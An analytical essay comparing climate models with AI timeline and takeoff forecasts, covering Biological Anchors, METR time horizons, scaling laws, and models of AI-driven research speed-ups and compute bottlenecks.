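When a climate model is tuned to match past warming, feedbacks that are too strong can also offset a forcing that is too weak, so the match is little evidence that the feedbacks are right.

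### Climates that nobody has observed

Physical law is most useful where there are no observations to fit. Nobody has measured a modern climate with 600 parts per million of CO2, but physicists can measure in a laboratory how the gas absorbs radiation at that concentration. The relation between temperature and the maximum amount of water vapour air can hold will still apply in a warmer world, and so will the conservation laws.

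Models that learn from weather records lack this advantage. Schmidt reports that machine-learning systems trained on decades of weather data could forecast five to seven days ahead about as well as physics-based models. But the leading systems had no climate sensitivity, because their inputs did not include greenhouse gases. Adding them would not be enough, since the records cover only a small range of forcings and the climate of 2100 will lie outside it. AI timeline models have a similar problem if they extrapolate past trends into a period when AI does most of the research.

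Even the physical parts of a GCM contain approximations that may fail in extreme conditions. Kluft and colleagues note that fast radiation schemes can be inaccurate when CO2 or temperature is far outside the range used to calibrate them. The close link between the surface and the troposphere can also break down. Jeevanjee and colleagues give the example of smoke from a nuclear war, which could absorb so much sunlight high in the atmosphere that convection would nearly stop and the surface would cool while the air above it warmed.

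The conservation laws limit the total water and energy but do not determine where clouds form or how thick they are. Schmidt expects GCMs with machine-learned parameterisations to have much the same spread of sensitivities as other GCMs, because present-day observations alone are unlikely to settle how clouds and other feedbacks will change. Ice sheets obey the laws of mechanics, but modellers lack well-tested equations for how the ice fractures at its edges and slides over the ground.

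The way models represent living things is even further from basic physics. Carbon that leaves a forest has to go somewhere, but conservation of carbon does not determine how many trees will survive a hotter, drier century. In 1979, estimates of the carbon released since the early nineteenth century by clearing forests and expanding farmland ranged from 40 billion to more than 200 billion tons, and Charney's group did not know whether the remaining forests had begun to absorb more carbon.

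## How AI timeline models turn compute and trends into dates

AI timeline models produce dates by extending a trend until it reaches a chosen level, because they have no conservation laws to start from. The usual trend in 2020 was training compute, and since 2025 it has often been the length of tasks that AI systems can complete.

### Biological Anchors

Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report of 2020 was the best-known timeline forecast of the early 2020s. Cotra wanted to know when a developer could afford to train transformative AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the calculation had three steps:

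1. Cotra estimated how many operations the training would take. The main estimates assumed that the AI would need about as much computing power as a human brain. They also depended on how far ahead the AI had to plan, from seconds to years. Another estimate counted all the computation in animal brains over the whole of evolution. Cotra combined the estimates in a weighted average.
2. Cotra projected how much effective compute a developer could afford in each later year, by multiplying spending, operations per dollar and software efficiency.
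3. The forecast date was the year in which the affordable amount reached the required amount.

| Part of the calculation | What came from data | What Cotra assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed | Rough estimates of the brain's computing power | That the brain is a good guide; how far ahead the AI must plan; the weight of each estimate |
| Compute in 2020 | About 10²³ operations for GPT-3, then the most advanced system | Little |
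| Spending and hardware prices | Past trends and planned data centres | That the trends would continue |
| Software efficiency | Mainly one study of image recognition | That transformative AI would improve more slowly |

For software efficiency, Cotra relied mainly on a study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained image-recognition systems dating from 2012 to 2019. The newest needed about 44 times less computation than the oldest to reach the same accuracy, so efficiency had grown about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra assumed slower growth for transformative AI, about 1.3-fold a year, because researchers cannot directly optimise a system that nobody has built. Cotra acknowledged spending less time on this part of the model than on any other.

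The growth rates affect the date more than the brain comparisons, which were the critics' main target. If effective compute has to grow a trillion-fold, at Cotra's overall rate of about 3.6-fold a year, this takes about 22 years. A requirement ten times smaller makes the date less than two years earlier. If software efficiency grows at Hernandez and Brown's 1.7-fold a year instead of 1.3-fold, the date is nearly four years earlier. In Cotra's full forecast, spending grows more slowly in later decades, so the median date is later, around 2053. That now looks about twenty years too late, mainly because software improved much faster than Cotra assumed.

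The blogger Nostalgebraist objected at the time that a complicated model could depend on one or two values that its maker had mostly guessed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, distrusted the brain comparisons and expected researchers to find a new approach to AI that would make the calculation irrelevant. According to Astral Codex Ten, no such change had happened by 2026, and progress since 2020 has come from more effective compute.

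### Extrapolating the length of tasks

METR's time horizon avoids comparisons with the brain. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the details of the measurement. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times. METR runs each AI system six times on every task, and the fitted curve has the form

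log-odds of success = a − b log t

where t is the task's length and the log-odds are zero at a 50% chance of success. The 50% horizon is therefore the length at which log t equals a/b. This is an average over varied tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

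METR first published its seven-month doubling time in March 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. The doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, but it fell from 165 to 131 days for systems released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 days for those released since 2024. Changing the tasks therefore shortened the estimated doubling times for recent systems by about 20%.

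In November 2026, METR released another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with much longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a press report that the best systems now have a horizon of about one working week, and that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

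The growth rate is more reliable than the horizon of any single system. METR's January collection had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only 5 of them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the recent pace, that interval covers about 13 months of progress. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make all the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An error of that size would move a forecast by only about four months at the same pace.

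A steady doubling time for AI time horizons does not mean that AI ability grows by equal steps. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps the way degrees Celsius do. Forecasters can still extrapolate the time horizon, but its steady growth so far does not mean it must continue at the same rate.

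### The curve and the threshold

To get a date from the horizon, a forecaster has to guess how the horizon will grow and how long it must be to count as full automation. METR found that doubling at a constant rate fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. It rejected an S-shaped curve because growth had not slowed. But an S-shaped curve looks exponential early on, so these data cannot rule out a later slowdown.

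The threshold has even less data behind it. METR gives several reasons why an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could do everyone's job. The task times come from people new to the project, who take longer than an experienced employee would. Most of the tasks involve software, and all are clearly specified and automatically scored, while most jobs are messier and involve other people. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project guessed that AI would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months before it could seriously start improving itself, though the equivalent figure on METR's chart might be very different.

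Suppose the horizon was 40 hours (one working week) on 20 November 2026. One forecaster sets the threshold for full automation at four working weeks (160 hours), and another sets it at a 50-week working year (2,000 hours). The first threshold is two doublings away and the second is about 5.6.

| Assumed growth | 160 hours | 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | January 2028 | March 2030 |
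| Doubling every 3.6 months | June 2027 | July 2028 |
| First doubling in 3.6 months, each later one 10% quicker | June 2027 | March 2028 |

The higher threshold delays the date by 13 months at the recent pace and by more than two years at the older pace. The shape of the curve hardly affects the date for the lower threshold but brings the date for the higher one forward by about four months. On the curve where doublings keep getting quicker, infinitely many doublings fit into 36 months, so the horizon would reach infinity in November 2029 and pass every threshold before then.

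The forecaster also has to decide whether METR's tasks are the right ones to extrapolate. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimated METR horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on work inside the two companies. At an 80% success rate, the METR horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at the recent pace. Naam inferred the METR horizons from a separate index of AI ability, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. Naam also found that the gap was growing, which would add more than 18 months to the forecast.

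Some research tasks also depend on judgment that METR's earlier collections did not test. In the November update, METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the resulting evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### What happens if compute slows

Extending a trend assumes that whatever produced it will continue. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, ask what would happen to the horizon if developers stopped adding compute so quickly. Their model has two equations:

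Y = F(AC)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

Y is the 50% horizon, C is training compute, and A is software efficiency, so AC is effective compute. The second equation gives the rate at which software improves. This rate depends on E, the compute for experiments, and β, how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of software efficiency soon settles at λ/β times that rate. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments each take a constant share of total research compute. Since both the horizon and compute grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025, the function F must be a power law, so each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor. The horizon's growth rate is then proportional to that of research compute. If compute grows half as fast, the horizon's doubling time rises from seven months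 to fourteen.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, developers had trained models of different sizes with nearly the same methods. Over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, a single slope accounted for about 91% of the variation in horizon, or 95% after a correction for inefficient training. Most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, and growth seemed to level off among the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

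They then used OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under that projection, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and one at 80% reliability arrives seven years later than under simple extrapolation. The second delay is longer because the 80% horizon starts out shorter, so more of its growth has to happen in the slow years.

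The seven-year delay depends heavily on the assumption that compute, not researchers, limits software progress. That assumption rules out a takeoff in which AI researchers speed up progress without extra compute. The historical data are weak evidence for it, because any two quantities that grow exponentially over the same period will have proportional growth rates, whether or not one causes the other.

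Recent progress is harder for the model to explain. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows tenfold a year, compared with about 3.3-fold when it doubles every seven months. In the model, this would require research compute to grow almost twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, or about tenfold a year if it had previously kept pace with the horizon, as OpenAI's roughly did. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending on compute is growing threefold a year. That figure covers more than research, and falling chip prices make compute grow faster than spending, but they would have to add another factor of three every year. Something else probably caused much of the speed-up, possibly test-time compute, which means letting a system reason for longer before it answers. Astral Codex Ten dates a change in the horizon trend to the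 introduction of test-time compute around 2024, and Whitfill and colleagues' equations leave it out.

### Whether scaling laws can take the place of physics

The closest thing to physical law in these models is a scaling law, a formula that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. It predicts loss, a measure of how badly an AI model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. A well-known version from 2022 has the form

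L = L₀ + a/N^p + b/D^q

L is the loss, N is the number of adjustable values in the model, and D is the amount of text in the training data. The constants L₀, a, b, p and q come from the fit. Doubling N or D reduces the loss by a predictable amount, which shrinks as L approaches L₀.

Scaling laws have a good record by the standards of fitted formulas. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported that some of these trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude, a range that few regularities in economics cover. Developers can fit the formula to small training runs and use it to plan a large one before paying for it. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, still regards loss as an excellent research tool and notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Sarma and colleagues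 count scaling laws, hardware economics and investment among the inputs with genuine predictive value. Compute also has a limit as firm as a conservation law, since a developer cannot use more operations than its chips can perform in the time available.

Even so, a scaling law is more like the cooling rate of 6.5°C per kilometre of height in Manabe and Wetherald's column of air than like conservation of energy, because it too summarises observations. Physicists can calculate how that cooling rate should change as moist air warms, so they can correct it for a climate nobody has seen. No established theory gives a similar correction for scaling laws. Their constants also depend on the training method and the data, which developers keep changing, whereas the way CO2 absorbs infrared radiation does not change.

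A timeline model also has to convert loss into ability, and this conversion is a separate assumption. Kaplan compared several OpenAI models by pretraining loss and by Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
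| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but very different abilities, and GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss but scored below both o1 and o3. The main reason is that pretraining loss does not include the effects of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet each had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

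Loss can also improve without a matching gain in ability. METR found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, but the capability index had not sped up as much. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output. A forecaster who fitted the relation between loss and ability before 2024 would have missed the gains from reinforcement learning, and one who assumed it was stable in 2026 would have overestimated how much ability improved as loss fell.

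### Compute that outsiders have to guess

Climate modellers can get the amount of CO2 in the air from public measurements, but outside AI forecasters usually have to estimate the compute behind each model because developers keep it secret. In December 2026, Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many had taken far fewer. The models below that threshold included some that had advanced the frontier. Outsiders had generally guessed too high. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports McCandlish's view that much of the recent gain in ability came from better algorithms.

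The disclosure gives an upper limit for most models rather than a figure for each. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), it covers both pretraining and reinforcement learning. A reply there notes that the largest models, such as Claude Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶ operations, since the disclosure says only "most".

Forecasters often calculate software progress as the improvement that compute does not explain, so overestimating the growth in compute also makes them underestimate the growth in software efficiency. Suppose they had the right compute figure for a 2023 model but thought a 2026 model had used three times its actual compute. They would underestimate software progress over those three years by a factor of three, or about 1.44 a year. If efficiency had really grown 4.3-fold a year, they would think it had grown threefold. They would then overestimate how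 much a limit on the size of training runs would slow AI. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in any one training run.

If outsiders had overestimated every model's training compute by the same factor, the growth rates they calculated would still be right. But a forecast that compares present compute with a fixed requirement, as Biological Anchors does, would be somewhat too early. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a threefold overestimate would make the predicted date about six months too early.

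Compute is still important. Kaplan considers it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers also need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. Whitfill and colleagues' model uses total research compute, so small training runs do not contradict it. Total spending is also easier to estimate from outside than the compute behind a single model. You's figure for Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 is nearly $10 billion. To use such a figure in a timeline model, a forecaster has to guess how much of it paid for research and how much for serving customers.

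## How takeoff models represent AI speeding up AI research

A timeline model can treat research effort as an outside input from people. A takeoff model covers a period when AI does much of the research, so it has to calculate research effort from the AI's capabilities. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the resulting feedback loop, in which each improvement in AI enlarges the research workforce. Takeoff models differ mainly in how they represent this loop and what can slow it down.

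### The growth equation

Most takeoff models start from an equation that economists use for the production of ideas:

(1/A) dA/dt = c R^a A^(−b)

The left side is the growth rate of A, software efficiency. R is research effort, and c is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent a measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent b measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Whitfill and colleagues used the same equation to study slowdowns in compute, with compute for experiments as the research effort.

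While people do the research, R depends on hiring. If b is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays constant, the growth rate falls by 29% each time software doubles. Once AI supplies the effort, R rises with A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Putting A in place of R gives

(1/A) dA/dt = c A^(a−b)

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(a−b), so the next doubling takes 2^(b−a) times as long as the last.

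Suppose the first doubling takes six months. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, each doubling takes 2^(−0.1), or 0.933, times as long as the one before, so the doublings take 6 months, 5.6 months, 5.2 months and so on. These times add up to 6/(1 − 0.933), or about 90 months, so mathematically, infinitely many doublings fit into about 7.5 years. With b = 0.7, each doubling takes 1.07 times as long as the one before, and the total time grows without limit.

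| | a = 0.6, b = 0.5 | a = 0.6, b = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 0.933 | 1.07 |
| Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 3.7 years | 7.0 years |
| Time for 20 doublings (about a million-fold) | 5.6 years | 20.9 years |
| Time for all doublings | 7.5 years | No limit |

A small change in a number that is very hard to measure therefore turns an explosion into a slowdown. The two paths also look alike at first. The second doubling takes 5.6 months on the explosive path and 6.4 on the slowing one, a difference of about 25 days. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) points out that the equation alone does not show how early an observer could distinguish acceleration from steady exponential growth, or how uncertain the date of an explosion is.

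Modellers often combine the exponents into r = a/b, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Progress speeds up if r is above 1. Here r is 1.2 in the first case and 0.86 in the second.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) added this loop to Cotra's Biological Anchors. Davidson wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder now named Coefficient Giving. The report estimates how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them.

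The most important parameter is the gap in effective compute between those two points. Davidson's best guess was a factor of 10,000, but he considered anything from 10 to 100 million plausible, and the evidence from machine learning and biology was weak. The model simulates how quickly spending, better chips and better software would close the gap. It treats research as many tasks that all have to get done, so the tasks AI cannot do limit how fast research can go. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the other 10% at their old pace, research would go only ten times as fast.

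Davidson reported the effect of each step:

| Calculation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Effective compute grows about threefold a year, with no help from AI | 8 years |
| Human investment modelled in more detail, with more bottlenecks | 12 years |
| AI also automates part of the research and the economy | 5 years |
| Median when the uncertain parameters vary | 3 years |

Feedback from AI shortened the best-guess takeoff from 12 years to 5. Across runs with different parameters, takeoff took less than 0.8 years in a tenth of cases and more than 12.5 years in another tenth. Although it was not the main focus of the work, Davidson also expected the step from AGI to superintelligence to take less than a year, because AGI would multiply software research effort more than tenfold.

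Davidson's model gave a median date of 2043 for AGI, ten years earlier than Biological Anchors, even though Davidson used the same estimates of the compute AGI would require. Compute and software have since grown faster than Davidson expected. According to the AI Futures Project, updating the model for this moves its median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The model leaves out shortages of training data and the delay between developing an AI system and deploying it.

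### GATE and the wider economy

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, places AI development inside a model of the world economy in *GATE* (2025). One part of the model turns investment into effective compute, another turns that compute into automated work, and a third calculates economic output and how much of it goes back into AI.

GATE uses the same growth equation for software, but R is annual spending in dollars. Epoch chose this to avoid tracking how many human and AI researchers the money pays for. The feedback loop therefore runs through the economy. AI automates work, which raises output, and some of the extra output pays for chips and research.

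Epoch took the model's default values from several sources. The value for human labour, a = 0.4, comes from the history of Stockfish, a chess program with unusually good records. Epoch multiplied this by 0.35 to convert labour into money, which gives 0.14. It set b at 0.32 because studies of several kinds of software suggested that r is about 1.25, and 0.4/1.25 is 0.32. With these values, spending has to rise nearly fivefold each time software doubles to keep the pace of progress steady. The compute needed to automate all work, 10^36.5 operations, comes from Cotra's report.

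GATE also limits how far and how fast the loop can run. New chip factories take about two years to build, and expanding chip supply faster than usual costs disproportionately more. Software efficiency grows more slowly as it approaches a maximum. Epoch calls this maximum highly speculative and allows anything from 50 times to 100 million times the 2025 level. Its paper gives the default as 10,000 times in one place and 100,000 times in another. A limit of 10,000 times would stop the explosion in the first worked case after about 13 doublings.

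GATE projects economic growth, investment, automation and the size of training runs over time. According to the AI Futures Project, AGI arrives in 2034 with GATE's median parameters. GATE omits shortages of training data and competition between AI companies. It also omits AI's effect on research outside AI, and Epoch thinks this omission may make GATE's estimates of economic growth too low.

### A software-only explosion

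Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) starts later, when AI has fully automated AI research, and models what happens if the number of chips stays fixed. Without growth in chips or the economy, the result depends mostly on r. The paper's central estimate of r is 1.2, based on progress in computer vision, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

In the AI Futures Project's formula, each doubling of research speed takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. That is 89% as long at Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of r, 2.8 times as long at the bottom of their range, and 61% as long at the top.

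Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares this estimate with others, including those of Erdil and colleagues (2024) and Ho and Whitfill (2025):

| Estimate | Software studied | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
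| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running recent AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Only the estimate for language models has a range of r entirely above 1. Tadepalli's own estimate of r is 1.07. It assumes that AI efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year while the staff of leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold, and takes the ratio of the logarithms. If efficiency had grown 2.3-fold a year, r would be below 1, and published estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten.

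Tadepalli adds a second condition for an explosion. AI must also take over new kinds of research task quickly enough, or the tasks that still need people will limit overall progress. Tadepalli combined METR's time horizons with the lengths of METR's tasks and found that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that people still do. This gives a central return of 3.45, well above the 1 needed to meet the condition, but the range of 0.60 to 8.22 extends below that threshold. The estimate assumes that real research has the same mix of task lengths as METR's collection.

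When Tadepalli varied all the inputs, both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 runs. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are too noisy and come from past AI development. The growth rate of efficiency matters more than all the other inputs combined. None of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

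Tadepalli also counts only researchers as research effort, although companies were buying many more chips for experiments over the same years. If some of the gain in efficiency came from those chips, adding researchers alone would achieve less than you would predict from r.

### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

The December 2025 AI Futures Model divides the automation of research into three stages, the first of which ends with the Automated Coder. To estimate when that will arrive, the project originally extrapolated time horizons, but since mid-2026 it has given the most weight to uplift from AI. In a simplified version of the method, Kokotajlo puts the present uplift for coding at a factor of 2 and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. He expects the amount above 1 to double every five months, so it would grow from 1 to 19 in about 21 months.

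Automated coding lets a company set up experiments faster, but the company soon runs short of chips to run them on. Further progress then depends on research taste, the project's term for skill in setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. The second stage ends when AI matches the company's best human researcher in this skill. In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers until it becomes superintelligent or its self-improvement peters out.

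Whether the loop can sustain itself through better taste alone depends on three estimates:

- how much more a top researcher gets from each experiment than a typical one, which Lifland put at 3.7 times and later at 4
- how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, which the project estimated from how fast AI has passed through the human range on other measures
- how fast ideas get harder to find

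With Lifland's median values from December 2025, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last if only research taste improved. The ratio of each doubling time to the previous one is 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1), so raising 0.248 by 27% would make every doubling take the same time. In 38% of simulations the doublings got faster. The full model also includes growth in chips and coding ability, so takeoff can still be fast when improvements in taste alone would not sustain it.

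The project admits to guessing at parameter values, and the form of its takeoff model is also in doubt. Kokotajlo expected little evidence on takeoff to arrive during 2026, and thought disputes about how to model it mattered more at this stage than better parameter values.

In its mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. In response, Lifland raised his median estimate of how quickly taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3 in the model's units, while Kokotajlo was already using 3. The P-Zero results cover taste only up to the level of human experts, but the third stage depends on how taste improves beyond that level.

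The same update made very fast takeoffs less likely. A company has to train a new AI system before it benefits from many software improvements. The earlier version left this out, and the new one simulates those training runs. One of the forecasters also gives a 25% chance that takeoff cannot take less than six months, to allow for delays that the model may have missed. But the model leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up chip design and production, which would make very slow takeoffs less likely.

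### Whether a shortage of chips would stop the loop

The main technical objection to a software-only explosion is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas. Better software can let the same chips run many more AI researchers, but if every promising idea needs a large test run, most of those researchers will be waiting for computing power to test their ideas.

The force of this objection depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily a company can replace one input with another. If it is zero, the company needs labour and compute in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries. If it is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derived what an explosion would require in each case. In the symbols of the growth equation, their conditions are:

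| Elasticity between labour and compute | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | a is greater than b |
| Exactly 1 | a times labour's share of research input is greater than b |
| Below 1 | b is negative, so ideas get easier to find |

Whitfill and Wu find the last condition fairly implausible, because it would mean that a constant number of human researchers is enough to cause an explosion. The condition in the middle case is also hard to meet. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* puts labour's share between 12% and 35%. With a = 0.6 and a share of 35%, the exponent on labour falls to 0.21. If b is 0.5, each doubling then takes 22% longer than the last, whereas without the bottleneck each took 7% less time.

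Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from how four AI companies divided their budgets from 2014 to 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. The size of this shift implied an elasticity of 2.58, which would make an explosion possible. They then repeated the calculation, replacing raw compute with the number of experiments at the scale of the newest models. Those models had grown so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which the bottleneck is tightest.

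The same 27 observations therefore support both sides, depending on what counts as an experiment. Neither estimate is reliable, because Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at most of the companies. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong, because the assumption largely determines the number of large experiments.

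One reply to the objection is that good researchers need fewer large experiments, because they choose them better and learn more from small ones. But in Whitfill and Wu's second version, this changes the condition for an explosion only if AI keeps getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones. A single improvement speeds up research once but leaves the bottleneck in place. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) also considers the months it takes to train an AI system from scratch, and concludes that there are possible ways around both limits. Lifland adds that a company with vast amounts of AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer chips.

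The models published or updated in 2026 use assumed or borrowed values for the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. The AI Futures Project's median is equivalent to about 0.87. Lifland avoided a value of exactly 1 because unlimited compute would then produce unlimited progress even with a fixed staff. METR's model does use 1. Thomas Kwa, who wrote it, finds that implication less implausible than Lifland does and expects the choice to have little effect, because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the relevant period.

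Tadepalli uses 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, for how far progress on one research task can make up for lack of progress on another. That value comes from GATE, where Epoch had derived it from studies of whole economies, not of AI research. Tadepalli's model also excludes the compute needed for experiments, so its 49% does not account for this objection.

In Whitfill and Wu's equations, a value of 0.87 would rule out a software-only explosion unless ideas got easier to find. The AI Futures Model can still produce one, because better research taste makes every experiment more valuable, rather than adding people to run them. The dispute over compute is therefore partly about how much better than the best human an AI could be at choosing experiments.

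### The main feedback, compared with a GCM

A takeoff model resembles a GCM more than a simple trend line does, because both have mechanisms and feedbacks that a critic can examine separately. The mathematics is also similar. The final warming from doubled CO2 is F/k, which rises steeply as k shrinks. In the growth equation, the total time for all doublings is the length of the first divided by 1 − 2^(b−a), and it rises steeply as a and b get closer together. If the first doubling takes six months, the total is 3.9 years when a and b differ by 0.2 and 14.7 years when they differ by 0.05.

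Physical law, however, establishes that extra CO2 warms the planet, and the main uncertainty is how much. No comparable law determines whether a is greater than b, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain for takeoff.

The main feedback in a takeoff model, AI speeding up AI research, can't be observed under the conditions being projected. GCMs have the same problem with some of their feedbacks, especially those from clouds. The estimates of r come from years when people did nearly all the research, and the models apply them to a time when AI does it. METR's note says that testing its model on data from before 2026 is probably not feasible, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

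Such measurements have begun. METR estimated the acceleration at Anthropic in November 2026, but people still did part of the research there. Sarma and colleagues argue that AI companies are best placed to track how much of their research AI is doing, but warn that competition and fear of regulation may make any one company reluctant to share the figures.

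## How climate models have done against past and later temperatures

Climate models have reproduced the warming of the past century, and after a volcanic eruption, one model correctly forecast the cooling that followed. Most warming projections published from 1970 onwards were also fairly accurate. Some of these successes are weaker evidence than others because the modellers already knew the temperatures their models were meant to reproduce.

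### The twentieth century

For each major IPCC report, modelling groups run their GCMs from the nineteenth century to the present, using the recorded changes in greenhouse gases, volcanic dust, sunlight and air pollution. CMIP3, CMIP5 and CMIP6 are three rounds of these experiments, run in about 2004, 2011 and 2020. *Comparing climate models with observations* (Zeke Hausfather, The Climate Brink, December 2025) compares all three with measured temperatures. The average of 23 CMIP3 models stayed close to the measured global temperature over the past century, except for brief periods in the 1900s and 1940s.

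The people who built these models knew the temperature record, and they tuned some of the models to match past warming, either directly or by adjusting climate sensitivity. The IPCC marks the tuned models with an asterisk in its chart of the CMIP6 hindcasts. A good match from one of them is weak evidence. Even without such tuning, models with high and low sensitivities can both match the warming since 1850, because they can simulate different amounts of cooling from air pollution.

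Tuning is less of a concern when a hindcast covers many quantities besides global temperature. Simpson, Shaw and colleagues (2025), in *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations*, reviewed 27 features of the climate and judged that models got both the direction and the size of the trend right for ten. These include the rise in atmospheric water vapour, the growing risk of marine heatwaves and the warming of the Arctic. Models also reproduced how the southern hemisphere's belt of westerly winds moved towards the pole as the ozone layer thinned, then stopped moving as ozone began to recover.

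### The last ice age and older warm periods

Ancient climates let modellers test GCMs over a much wider range of CO2. Modellers use 190 parts per million, less than half of today's concentration, for the height of the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago. They use 1,120 or 1,680 for the early Eocene, about 50 million years ago, because the true figure is uncertain. The IPCC has compared GCMs with both periods and a warm period about three million years ago. In all three, the average of the models falls within the range that geological evidence supports, although many individual models fall outside it.

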